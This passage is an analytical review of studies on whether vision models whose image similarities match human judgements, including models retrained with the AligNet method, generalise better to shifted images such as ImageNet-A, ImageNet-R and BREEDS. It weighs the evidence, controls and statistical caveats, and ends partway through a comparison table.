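To test robustness, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared the five most aligned models, the five closest to average alignment and the five least aligned. They used ImageNet-A to test robustness to adversarial examples, and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to test robustness to distribution shift. The table gives each group's average accuracy.

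| Test set | Alignment measure | Most aligned five | Middle five | Least aligned five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Pearson | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-A | triplet | 44.6% | 18.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet-R | Pearson | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-R | triplet | 54.3% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Pearson | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | triplet | 40.3% | 29.9% | 37.0% |

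The most aligned group comes first in every row and the middle group comes last. But the size of the lead depends heavily on how alignment is measured. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the most aligned models beat the least aligned by about 10 points when models are grouped by Pearson correlation, and by only 4 and 3 points when they are grouped by triplet score.

The ImageNet-A rows also fit the theory less well than they first appear. The theorem on adversarial examples predicts that the least aligned models will do worst, but they beat the middle group by a wide margin. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that the U-shape may return because counting wrong labels is a crude substitute for measuring disagreement about similarity.

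### How much weight the test can bear

The groups in the table contain 15 of the 491 models, and some of those 15 may be close relatives. The full list includes, for example, four versions of the BEiT network that differ in size and input resolution. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that models of the same design often have similar alignment. Almost all NFNet networks were highly aligned, and almost all MobileNets had low to medium alignment. A group of five may therefore represent one or two independent cases.

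The group averages are also not adjusted for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that, among models better than ResNet-50, each additional point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. At that rate, a lead of about 6 points in ordinary accuracy would be enough to produce the whole 50-point gap between the most aligned group and the middle one.

The correlations across all 491 models are partial correlations, which measure how two quantities vary together after removing what ImageNet accuracy predicts about each. They run from 0.15 to 0.24 over the three test sets and three alignment measures. These correlations are small, though with so many models they are very unlikely to be due to chance. ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, so it accounts for about 66% of the variation between models. Alignment, with a partial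 correlation of 0.24, accounts for about 6% of the remaining 34%, which is about 2% of the total. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the same calculation gives about 1%.

The adjustment also probably leaves some of the effect of general recognition skill in the figure of 0.24, because partial correlation assumes linear relationships, which do not hold for ImageNet-A.

Nor do these correlations measure whether more alignment goes with more robustness. To look for a U-shape, Sucholutsky and Griffiths replaced each model's alignment a with its squared distance from the average:

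z² = ((a − average alignment) / standard deviation)²

If the average alignment is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, models with alignments of 0.6 and 0.2 both get z² = 4. If both are robust, both raise the correlation, even though the second groups images very differently from people. Using alignment itself instead of z² gave slightly weaker correlations on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch and stronger ones on ImageNet-A. The evidence that robustness rises with alignment is therefore strongest on ImageNet-A, where the effect of ordinary accuracy is also hardest to separate out.

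The U-shaped curve in the data may not be the one the theory predicts. In the theory, the lowest point is where the model and people agree on half of all comparisons, but in the study it is at the average alignment of 491 particular models, which may be a different point. A badly aligned student can gain by reversing the teacher's answers only if it disagrees with people on more than half of all comparisons. Its similarities would then be roughly the opposite of theirs, which would be strange in a network that classifies photographs well. A more ordinary explanation is that some training methods produce capable networks that organise their representations in an unfamiliar way and are robust for reasons unrelated to the channel argument.

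Training differences may also explain the other end of the curve. Sucholutsky and Griffiths noticed that models first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, were both better aligned and better at few-shot learning, and that distillation seemed to improve both as well. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that larger and more varied training data substantially raised models' agreement with people, while enlarging networks trained only on ImageNet did not consistently raise it. Training on more varied data was also the main exception to the rule that accuracy under changed conditions follows ordinary accuracy. If varied data produce both human-like grouping and robustness, the two will be correlated across models even when neither causes the other. Adjusting for ImageNet accuracy doesn't rule this out.

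Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested how well alignment predicts performance on unfamiliar images, though only for few-shot learning. They measured alignment on photographs of natural objects and everyday things, then tested learning on colour photographs, greyscale pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. The relation between alignment and learning weakened for clothing and further for digits. They conclude that alignment predicts learning best on images similar to those used to measure it. This counts against a general claim about robustness, because shifted images by definition differ from ordinary ones.

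They conclude that human alignment is often a sufficient but not a necessary condition for robustness and good generalisation. There is good support for the claim that it isn't necessary, since the least aligned models were fairly robust. The claim that it is often sufficient is harder to defend because, although the five most aligned models did well on average, correlations around 0.2 are compatible with many well-aligned models being no more robust than their ordinary accuracy predicts.

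They also warn, based on the U-shape, that raising a model's alignment could harm it if it ends up in the middle range, and that it may be better to avoid alignment altogether where high alignment is out of reach. The study cannot confirm this because it compared finished models and did not change the alignment of any. Muttenthaler and colleagues did retrain models towards human judgements, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for every model they tried.

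### Later tests of the argument

The 491 classifiers do not include CLIP or DINOv2, and later researchers have tested parts of the argument but have not repeated the whole study on newer models. The best support comes from *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which uses a task where a computer teacher reveals the categories of a few items on a grid and the student must work out the rest. The researchers could vary how often the teacher was wrong separately from how much the teacher's arrangement of the items differed from the student's.

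In simulations and in an experiment with 480 human students, students generally learned better from teachers who were better aligned with them. The human students did about as well with a well-aligned teacher (0.8) who mislabelled 40% of the items as with a poorly aligned one (0.3) who made no mistakes. Among highly aligned teachers, it was less clear that better alignment improved learning, especially when each category filled one column of the grid, which people did not seem to expect.

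Sucholutsky and colleagues report no U-shape, but one was unlikely to appear in their set-up because the simulated students gave each item the category of the nearest labelled one and could not detect and reverse a systematic error. The experiment supports the idea that shared organisation makes teaching efficient. But no student had to recognise an object under changed conditions, so the experiment does not test whether few-shot learning leads to robustness.

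Brain recordings show a similar association between human likeness and performance. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared vision models with the brain activity of people viewing the same natural images. Models that matched the visual cortex better also tended to generalise better and to resemble one another more. Human-like organisation may help models generalise, but the results fit equally well with the view that good training pushes all models towards similar representations, which happen to resemble ours.

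The evidence for the claim about adversarial examples is weaker. Adversarial examples usually contain tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead the model under attack, unlike the photographs in ImageNet-A, which are unaltered. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested 118 models with such attacks. The strongest attack could change each colour value by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They measured alignment with 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a collection that compares models with recordings from primate brains and with human behaviour, and also includes ordinary engineering tests such as recognition at reduced contrast.

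Average agreement with brain recordings accounted for at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average agreement with human behaviour accounted for 7%, and only under the weakest attack. Under stronger attacks, many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness, meaning that more human-like models tended to do worse. Hoak and colleagues did not directly replicate the 491-model study, because they did not use its similarity judgements and looked for straight-line relations rather than a U-shape. Their results do show that more human-like models are not generally more robust once the type of attack and the type of human likeness change.

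In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse link, whether robust models are human-aligned. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes confidently disagreed, such as one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another, while the majority choice of other people matched them about 86% of the time.

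The average agreement with people across the four models had to be about 50%, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way choice, a person must agree with exactly one of them. It is more informative that none of the four stood out as more human-like than the others. Another 17 robust models, which played no part in making the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

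Alignment could still be sufficient for robustness without being necessary, since this result concerns models that became robust by another route. But the result rules out using robustness to small pixel changes as evidence that a model categorizes objects as people do. In tests by Hoak and colleagues, the benchmarks that best predicted resistance to attack measured something narrower than overall human likeness. Several measured whether a model classifies an object by its shape when its texture suggests a different object, and others compared models' responses to natural textures with those of early visual areas of the brain.

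## The case from retraining models on human judgements

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 classifiers that differed in design, data and training, so their study could not isolate the effect of alignment. A more direct test is to retrain a model so that its similarities between images are closer to human judgements, then compare it with the original. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with AligNet, using seven models trained in different ways, and measured both agreement with people and accuracy on shifted images.

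### The missing coarse levels

People group things at several levels. A poodle is a dog, a mammal, an animal and a living thing. Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that vision models represent similarities among close relatives, such as dog breeds, fairly well, but represent more distant relations, such as that between a dog and a fish, much less systematically. They suggest that this gap contributes to models' failures when images change.

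Ordinary training gives some reason to expect such a gap. A classifier learning ImageNet's 1,000 classes is penalised no more for mistaking a poodle for a truck than for mistaking it for a terrier, so training does not directly reward it for grouping all animals together. Mehta and Bonner's networks, trained on a handful of very broad classes, matched human judgements unusually well, which fits this explanation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also supports it. The paper compared large pretrained vision models with several sets of human judgements and found that the models generally agreed less with people on coarse similarity than on fine similarity.

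### Fitting a teacher to human choices

The obvious approach would be to train each model on the THINGS judgements, but these cover only 1,854 photographs, and Lampinen and Greff report that large models overfit them at once and forget much of what they knew. AligNet therefore starts by adjusting a single teacher model very lightly. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which learned from captioned web images and represents each image x as a list of 1,152 numbers. Its own weights stay frozen. Muttenthaler and colleagues add only an affine transformation, which mixes and rescales these numbers and then shifts them:

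x′ = Wx + b

S′ᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ + b) · (Wxⱼ + b)

W is a 1,152 × 1,152 table of weights, b is a list of 1,152 constants, and S′ᵢⱼ is the new similarity between images i and j. Together W and b contain about 1.3 million adjustable numbers.

Fitting these numbers to the raw odd-one-out choices would leave out people's uncertainty, because a single choice does not show whether the person found the triplet easy or almost impossible, and most THINGS triplets have only one answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a statistical model called VICE, which gives each object an average position and a spread on each of a set of dimensions. They draw 50 random sets of positions from these spreads, calculate the softmax probabilities of the three possible pairs for each set, and average the results. The result, p, estimates how likely people are to choose each pair as the most similar.

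The transformation is then fitted so that the teacher's own softmax probabilities, q, come close to p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch on one triplet:

D(p, q) = Σ p(pair) × ln[p(pair) / q(pair)]

The sum runs over the three pairs, and D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose people choose the three pairs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A teacher that assigns them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.16. One that assigns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a divergence of 0.96, although its most probable odd one out is the same. Fitting therefore penalises overconfidence as well as wrong answers.

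With 1.3 million adjustable numbers and so few photographs, W could still scramble the teacher's knowledge of fine distinctions. A second term discourages this:

total loss = average D(p, q) + λ × ‖W − w̄I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, w̄ is the average of W's diagonal entries, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of all squared entries. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero if W = 3I, which triples every representation and so leaves each image's nearest neighbours unchanged. For a 2 × 2 W with rows (1.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.8), w̄ = 1 and the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.18.

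The fitted teacher matches 61.7% of human choices on THINGS test triplets, up from 44.2%. This score is most of the way from chance to the noise ceiling.

### From the teacher to the students

The adjusted teacher can now label any number of new triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues used it to represent the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, then sorted these representations into 500 clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups nearby points. They then generated 10 million triplets, each containing two images drawn at random from one cluster and a third from a different cluster.

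The clusters matter because triplets drawn entirely at random are mostly uninformative. With 1,000 classes of equal size, only about 0.3% of random triplets contain two images of the same class, and many of the rest have no obvious answer. Students trained on random triplets were substantially worse at learning new classes from one example each. Using ImageNet's own class labels instead of the clusters made almost no difference.

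An average cluster holds about 2,560 images, as many as two ImageNet classes, so most pairs within a cluster are closely related. Information about broader categories comes mainly from the teacher's probabilities. In an invented example, a triplet contains two lizards and a bird, and the teacher's similarities are 3 for the lizard pair and 1 for each lizard–bird pair. The teacher then gives the lizard pair a probability of 0.79. If a bus replaces the bird, with a similarity of −1 for each lizard–bus pair, the probability rises to 0.96. The student can learn from this difference that birds are closer to lizards than buses are, even though the odd one out is obvious in both triplets.

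Finally, each student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. With t for the teacher's probabilities, u for the student's, θ for the student's weights and θ₀ for the weights it started with,

student loss = average D(t, u) + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The second term keeps the student close to its old weights, for the same reason that the teacher's penalty keeps W close to a uniform scaling. The teacher's softmax uses a temperature of 1 and the student's uses 100, which the researchers found by trial. The student therefore matches the teacher exactly only when the differences between its similarities are 100 times as large as the teacher's.

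Unlike with the teacher, every part of a student can change during training, but human answers influence it only through W and b. To find out how much this influence contributes, the researchers also trained students with a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgements.

### Agreement with people before and after

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of human judgements, called Levels, from 473 people because existing collections were not designed to separate levels of similarity. Levels uses three types of triplet made from ImageNet photographs. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet. The researchers drew images evenly from 717 categories so that ImageNet's many dog breeds would not dominate.

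People took longest on coarse triplets, with a median of 3.25 seconds, compared with 3.07 for fine and 2.04 for class-boundary triplets. They also agreed least on the coarse ones. The researchers measured agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four.

The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model agreed with people, before and after retraining. The three ViT models are small, base and large versions of one design, all trained as classifiers on ImageNet. CapPa learned to write captions, DINOv1, like DINOv2, learned from unlabelled images, and SigLIP is a smaller version of the teacher.

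| Model | THINGS | Levels, coarse | Levels, fine | Levels, class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39 → 59 | 40 → 67 | 51 → 59 | 92 → 94 |
| ViT-B | 35 → 60 | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
| ViT-L | 35 → 61 | 35 → 69 | 41 → 60 | 94 → 94 |
| CapPa | 41 → 62 | 43 → 66 | 49 → 60 | 70 → 93 |
| DINOv1 | 47 → 61 | 52 → 66 | 63 → 63 | 90 → 94 |
| DINOv2 | 51 → 62 | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
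| SigLIP | 43 → 63 | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| Agreement between people | 67 | 62 | 66 | 89 |

Retraining improved every model on coarse triplets, to between 66 and 69%, above the 62% at which people agree with one another. The retrained models are closer to the pooled opinion than a typical person is, but this does not make them better judges than people. If three people choose the starfish and two choose the cat, a model that chooses the starfish counts as correct, although two of the five people disagree with it.

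ViT-L shows the change most clearly. Before retraining, it was the best model at class boundaries but barely better than guessing on coarse triplets; afterwards, it was the best at both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large multimodal model from 2025, answered the same questions from a written prompt and scored 61% on coarse triplets. That was better than every unretrained model in the table but well below the retrained ones.

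The results only partly support the hypothesis about coarse levels. Before retraining, the seven models fell short of human agreement by an average of about 17 points on coarse triplets and 14 on fine ones, so they did not represent fine similarity much better than coarse. They did separate classes well. Retraining added about 23 points on coarse triplets and 9 on fine ones. This difference may partly reflect the training material, because THINGS compares different kinds of object and contains hardly any information about similarity within a category. Muttenthaler and colleagues were surprised that fine judgements improved at all. They suggest that the students combined the coarse human structure with the teacher's existing knowledge of fine detail.

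The improvement also appears on judgements collected by other methods. When people arranged images on a screen by similarity, the rank correlation between their arrangements and ViT-B's similarities rose from 0.06 to 0.75 in one collection and from 0.05 to 0.66 in another. Agreement with similarity ratings within single categories rose for animals and cars but did not clearly change for fruits, vegetables and furniture. The researchers point out that THINGS contains more animals and vehicles, so the benefit may depend on what the original participants judged.

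Retraining also made the students' uncertainty more like people's. On coarse triplets, the original models' uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with how long people took to answer. After retraining, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.5.

### How the categories move

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the distances between the students' representations of ImageNet images before and after retraining. Representations generally grew during training, which increases every distance, so the researchers compared each change with the average change in the same model and expressed the difference in standard deviations. A negative number in the table means a pair moved closer together relative to other pairs. The example pairs come from Lampinen and Greff.

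| Relation between the two images | Example | ViT-B | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| same narrow category | two golden retrievers | −1.73 | −2.25 |
| same basic category | poodle and golden retriever | −1.51 | −1.99 |
| same broad category | owl and poodle | −0.75 | −0.62 |
| different broad categories | owl and truck | +0.40 | +0.47 |

The order follows the human hierarchy, although the training never included the hierarchy's category names. Representations of living things also moved closer to one another and away from those of non-living things. The researchers examined every layer of ViT-B and found larger changes in later layers, as expected from a method that trains on the final representation.

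The lizard example left open whether retraining only moves all lizards towards the other animals or also brings different photographs of the same lizard closer together. The top row of the table bears on this question. Two photographs of golden retrievers usually differ in background, lighting and pose, and such pairs moved closest of all. Retraining therefore seems to have reduced the combined effect of these differences relative to differences between categories. However, the measurement cannot separate the effects of background, lighting and pose. It also used ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same kind of image the students had just trained on, so it gives no direct evidence about a dog photographed in an unusual place or under coloured light.

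### Why regrouping should help with new class members

The broad classes in the BREEDS task Entity-13 include "reptile" and "produce". The training reptiles include the Gila monster, the agama and the Indian cobra, and the test reptiles include the green lizard and the American chameleon. The training examples of produce include broccoli and cucumber. A linear probe has to learn to separate the two classes using only the training subtypes, and then classify the green lizard as a reptile.

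Suppose only one direction in the representation matters. In the original model, the training reptiles are centred at 2 and the training produce at 8, so the probe puts the boundary at 5. A green lizard, which resembles a plant in colour and texture, is at 6, so the probe labels it produce. Now suppose retraining leaves the training reptiles at 2, moves the produce to 12 and moves the green lizard to 4. The boundary is now at 7, and the lizard is well within the reptile side. The probe was trained without green lizards in both cases, but it succeeds after retraining because the representation already places the lizard near the other reptiles.

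This mechanism is plausible and matches the observed changes in distance. It works only if the unfamiliar subtype moves along with the familiar ones. If retraining had moved only the agama and the cobra away from vegetables, the green lizard would have stayed where it was.

### Results on BREEDS

For each model, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze the representation, trained a linear probe on the training subtypes and tested it on other subtypes. Retraining improved accuracy for all the pretrained models on all four BREEDS tasks. Models that started with low accuracy gained the most. Among the three ViT classifiers, the smallest scored best before retraining and the largest scored worst, and retraining reversed this order on every task.

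The teacher network also improved when the researchers retrained it on the triplets that its adjusted version had labelled, and some students outperformed it on Entity-30. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the human part of the data matters more here than the teacher's own knowledge. A model that only copied itself should indeed gain little. But the retraining also added 10 million comparisons of ImageNet photographs, selected to show which images belong together, which could help a model even without human judgements.

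Santurkar and colleagues trained whole networks on some subtypes and tested them on others, so the test subtypes were new to the entire network. AligNet, however, draws its triplets from all of ImageNet, which includes every BREEDS subtype. A student has therefore seen green lizards during retraining, and the adjusted teacher's clusters and probabilities have indicated which other images they resemble. The test subtypes are new only to the probe. The ViT classifiers had already learned all the subtypes by name before retraining, so exposure to the photographs alone cannot explain their gains, but being taught how the subtypes relate to one another could.

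Another experiment shows how closely BREEDS matches what models learn from AligNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a ViT-B with random starting weights on the AligNet triplets alone. It did as well as the pretrained students on Entity-13 and Entity-30 and only slightly worse on Living-17 and Non-living-26, but far worse on the ImageNet variants. The BREEDS gains are good evidence that retraining organises ImageNet's classes into useful broader groups, but weaker evidence that the model can handle kinds of object it has never seen.

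These gains also do not show that a model copes with new backgrounds or lighting, because BREEDS does not deliberately vary either. Some backgrounds may change along with the subtype, since geckos are typically photographed on walls and chameleons on branches. But BREEDS does not include the same gecko in both settings, so we cannot tell from a higher score whether the model has become less sensitive to the background.

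### Results on ImageNet-A and other variants

On ImageNet-A, retraining raised the accuracy of every pretrained model in the main comparison. The average gain was 5.6 points and the largest was 9.5 points. CapPa's accuracy rose to 1.6 times its previous value. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the improvements as comparable to those from methods designed specifically for robustness.

Those gains are large compared with the average of 2.6 points over all models and ImageNet variants, but they may reflect small improvements in ordinary recognition, which ImageNet-A magnifies. At the 8-to-1 rate that Taori and colleagues found, an ordinary gain of 0.7 points would produce the whole 5.6. The retrained models gained an average of 1.5 points on ImageNet ReaL, a version of the ordinary test set with corrected labels. The comparison is rough, because the 8-to-1 rate comes from complete classifiers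 and the AligNet gains come from linear probes, but it leaves open whether the models have gained any effective robustness on ImageNet-A.

The original training still matters more than the retraining. After retraining with AligNet, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B labels 15.2% of ImageNet-A correctly, while the SigLIP model of the same size reaches 37%. This gap of about 22 points is more than twice the largest gain from AligNet.

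On ImageNet-R, the collection of artworks and other renditions, the average gain was 1.4 points, but the SigLIP models became slightly worse. Results on ImageNet-C were similarly mixed, and the newer SigLIP2 gained almost nothing or lost accuracy on the variants as a group. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that AligNet gives models clearer concepts but is not meant to correct errors caused by image damage or artistic style. This claim is narrower than the paper's general statement that alignment improves robustness, and it fits the results better.

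Retraining also improved learning from very few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had found only a correlation between this ability and alignment. With one labelled image per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image dataset. With ten images per class, the average gain grew with model size, from 2.4 points for ViT-S to 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. The experiment does not test the U-shaped relation that Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted, because retraining brought every model to a high level of agreement with human judgements and the researchers did not report performance at intermediate levels.

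### Limits and later work

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. Their models assign each pair of images a fixed similarity, whereas people's judgements depend on context and on relations among more than two things. Judgements also vary between people, perhaps systematically between cultures. Since human judgement contains errors and contradictions, a technical system should not necessarily copy it perfectly.

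Several members of the team have since worked on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used judgements in which people saw a reference image and picked the two most similar images from eight others, and turned these choices into triplets with the reference image as context. One triplet shows a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. With a deer as the reference image, people pick the canoe, because the cart image includes a horse.

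Their method computes a different similarity for each context c:

s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢ · A_c x̃ⱼ

The representations x̃ are adjusted and scaled to equal length, and A_c is a table of weights that a small network calculates from the context image. The network can give more weight to features that distinguish animals when the context is a deer, and to other features when it is a boat. Born and colleagues trained this part on about a million triplets and tested it on other triplets, with these results.

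| Model | No adjustment | With context |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 53.9% |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9% | 67.2% |

In the column without adjustment, AligNet improves agreement on human data that it was not fitted to. In the other column, where the models have learned from human choices in context, its advantage depends on the model, and it adds 13 points to the ViT but only 0.3 to SigLIP. SigLIP's original representation must already have contained most of the information needed to match people, but plain similarity did not reveal it.

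Context also makes it harder to define a stable judgement. People group images differently when the reference image changes, so a human-like model should too, but it should not change its grouping just because a dog was photographed in front of a lake. Born and colleagues did not test robustness, and a model that adjusts its similarities to a context image could in principle also respond to that image's background.

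*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 162 vision models. The researchers ran each model on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each THINGS object, and broke down the model's similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions. Some dimensions, such as one for animals, recur in many models, and the researchers call these universal. Others appear in few models, and people who looked at the images scoring highest on them usually could not say what the images had in common.

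Mahner and colleagues also compared nine AligNet models with their original versions. Average agreement with human odd-one-out choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The retrained models better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Eight of the nine also had more universal dimensions than before.

This last result is indirectly relevant to changed conditions. Across the 162 models, the values of more universal dimensions depended more on which object a photograph showed and varied less among the 12 photographs of one object (rank correlation 0.63). If the same holds for the dimensions that AligNet adds, retrained models should respond more uniformly to different photographs of the same mug. Mahner and colleagues did not report that measurement for the AligNet models, and their photographs differ in many ways at once.

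## The case that teachers, training data and scale explain the gains

An AligNet student learns from a teacher that had already trained on millions of captioned web images, and human judgements only adjusted that teacher. Through the teacher's triplets, a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet photographs can therefore learn some of what a stronger network learned from far more varied images. If broad training data make models robust, the student could become more robust simply by copying its teacher.

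On this view, a student should gain about as much from a teacher that was not fitted to human choices as from one that was. Weak models should gain the most, and models about as accurate as the teacher should gain little. The students' accuracy on shifted images should also be about what their accuracy on ordinary images predicts.

### A teacher without human judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran the control that this argument calls for, under the name UnaligNet. They skipped the fitting to THINGS, used the original SigLIP-So400m to label the triplets, and trained the students on the result. Any gain then splits into two parts:

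total gain = (control − base model) + (AligNet − control)

The first bracket is what the teacher and the triplet training alone contribute, and the second is what the human judgements add. The table shows agreement with people, averaged over the seven students described earlier.

| Test | Base model | Control | AligNet | Share of the gain already in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% | 34% |
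| Levels, coarse | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 45% |
| Levels, fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65% |
| Levels, class boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 67% |

Human judgements account for most of the gain on THINGS and a little over half on coarse triplets, but about two thirds of the gain on the finer comparisons appears without them. These figures are averages, and the results differ widely between students. In the control, students copied the unadjusted teacher, which scores 50% on coarse triplets. This raised ViT-L, which started below the teacher, from 35% to 58%, but lowered DINOv2, which started above it, from 57% to 49%.

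The teacher matters more than the human judgements for one-shot accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that AligNet's accuracy was much closer to the control's than to the base models', and they attribute the improvement largely to the teacher and the distillation method. The human judgements still gave AligNet a small but statistically significant advantage over the control (p < 0.01), in a test that allowed for the same models appearing on many datasets. AligNet beat the control in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, where about 55 would be expected if the judgements made no difference.

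Muttenthaler and colleagues report no results for the control on BREEDS, ImageNet-A or the other ImageNet variants, so the human contribution is unknown on the tests that support the robustness claim. If the one-shot pattern held on ImageNet-A, most of the average gain of 5.6 points would come without human data. BREEDS could differ, because models do better on it when they capture broad groupings, which the human judgements changed most in the students. Lampinen and Greff write that making models more human-aligned also makes them better vision models, but they do not mention the control.

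### Human judgements without the teacher

Muttenthaler and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training DINOv1 and SigLIP directly on the human choices in THINGS, without the teacher. They tried many training settings, and in almost every case one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the base model. The models agreed with people less than AligNet-trained models did even on THINGS, which suggests overfitting.

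This result shows that AligNet needs more than the human choices, but it doesn't show that the choices are useless. Direct training used 1,854 photographs, whereas AligNet used more than a million, so the two procedures differ in their training images as well as in the teacher.

A gentler version freezes each model's weights and fits only the transformation W and b to the human judgements. DINOv2, CapPa and SigLIP, all trained on large and varied collections, then reached 60.5 to 61.5% on THINGS, close to their AligNet scores. The three ViT classifiers trained on ImageNet reached only 44 to 50%. Broad training had apparently already given the first three models most of the information needed to match people, and fitting to the human judgements reweighted it. The ImageNet classifiers lacked much of it in usable form and had to get it from the teacher.

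When Muttenthaler and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet photographs used for retraining over three orders of magnitude, one-shot accuracy rose only slightly with more images. More triplets helped more, with diminishing returns. The original training has a much larger effect. The ViT-B trained on AligNet alone reached about 27% one-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

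### Smaller gains for stronger students

Among three image-text models of the same size, those that started out stronger gained less from AligNet. CLIP, the oldest, generally gained more than SigLIP but still finished below it. SigLIP2, the newest and strongest, gained less than SigLIP. AligNet improved SigLIP2 in most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests, but had a negligible or even harmful effect on the ImageNet variants.

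We would expect this if students are catching up with a teacher. Limited room for improvement explains it less convincingly, at least on ImageNet-A, where even the retrained SigLIP mislabels 63% of the images. SigLIP2 may also have learned things that the older teacher had not, so that copying the teacher reduced its accuracy somewhat, much as DINOv2 lost agreement with people in the control.

The result is hard to explain if human-like grouping itself brings robustness. SigLIP2's accuracy on shifted images should then have risen, provided that its agreement with people rose as much as the other students' did. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using the largest SigLIP2 as a stronger teacher. If SigLIP2 students then improved on the ImageNet variants with the same human judgements, the stronger teacher would be the likely cause.

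### The comparison with other training methods

Muttenthaler and colleagues claim that AligNet's gains are comparable to those of dedicated robustness methods. They base this claim on a table in their supplement that compares two AligNet models with results from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which tested 55 classifiers.

The most striking difference in the table is on ImageNet-C. An ordinary ViT-B scores 34.3 and the AligNet version 72.3. But Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy on this set. They report 1 − mCE, which divides the model's errors by AlexNet's. If AlexNet's error rate were the same for every kind of damage, the conversion would be

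accuracy = 1 − (1 − score) × AlexNet's error rate

If AlexNet's error rate were 80%, a figure chosen for illustration, a score of 34.3% would correspond to an accuracy of about 47%. The AligNet figure appears to be plain accuracy, so much of the 38-point gap comes from the difference in scoring. A real gain of 38 points would also be hard to reconcile with the average ImageNet-C gain of 1.8 points across all the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained.

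The two ViT-B models also have different weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained their own model and measured it with a linear probe, while Liu and colleagues tested a complete classifier. The difference between the two rows therefore does not isolate the effect of AligNet on any test set.

"Comparable" refers mainly to adversarial training, the method Muttenthaler and colleagues say AligNet roughly matches. Adversarial training is a weak baseline for changes in natural photographs, since Liu and colleagues found that it made almost all the architectures they tested less robust to natural shifts. The ViT was an exception on average, but even its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 11.4% to 8.9%. A ViT-B pretrained with masked autoencoding, which involves filling in hidden parts of images, scored 37.7% on ImageNet-A, more than twice the AligNet ViT-B's 15.2%. The table has no AligNet results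 for ObjectNet or ImageNet-V, the two sets in it that deliberately vary background or viewpoint.

### Whether the gains exceed what ordinary accuracy predicts

Several models that Liu and colleagues tested label ordinary ImageNet photographs about as accurately as the AligNet ViT-B, so comparing them with it gives a rough check of effective robustness. The comparison models below learned from ImageNet alone. T2T-14 is a transformer, like ViT-B, while ResNet and DenseNet are older convolutional designs. The last row gives an estimated score for a transformer with 77.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs, taken from a straight line between the results for ViT-B and T2T-14.

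| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B with AligNet | 77.6% | 65.4% | 15.2% | 40.2% |
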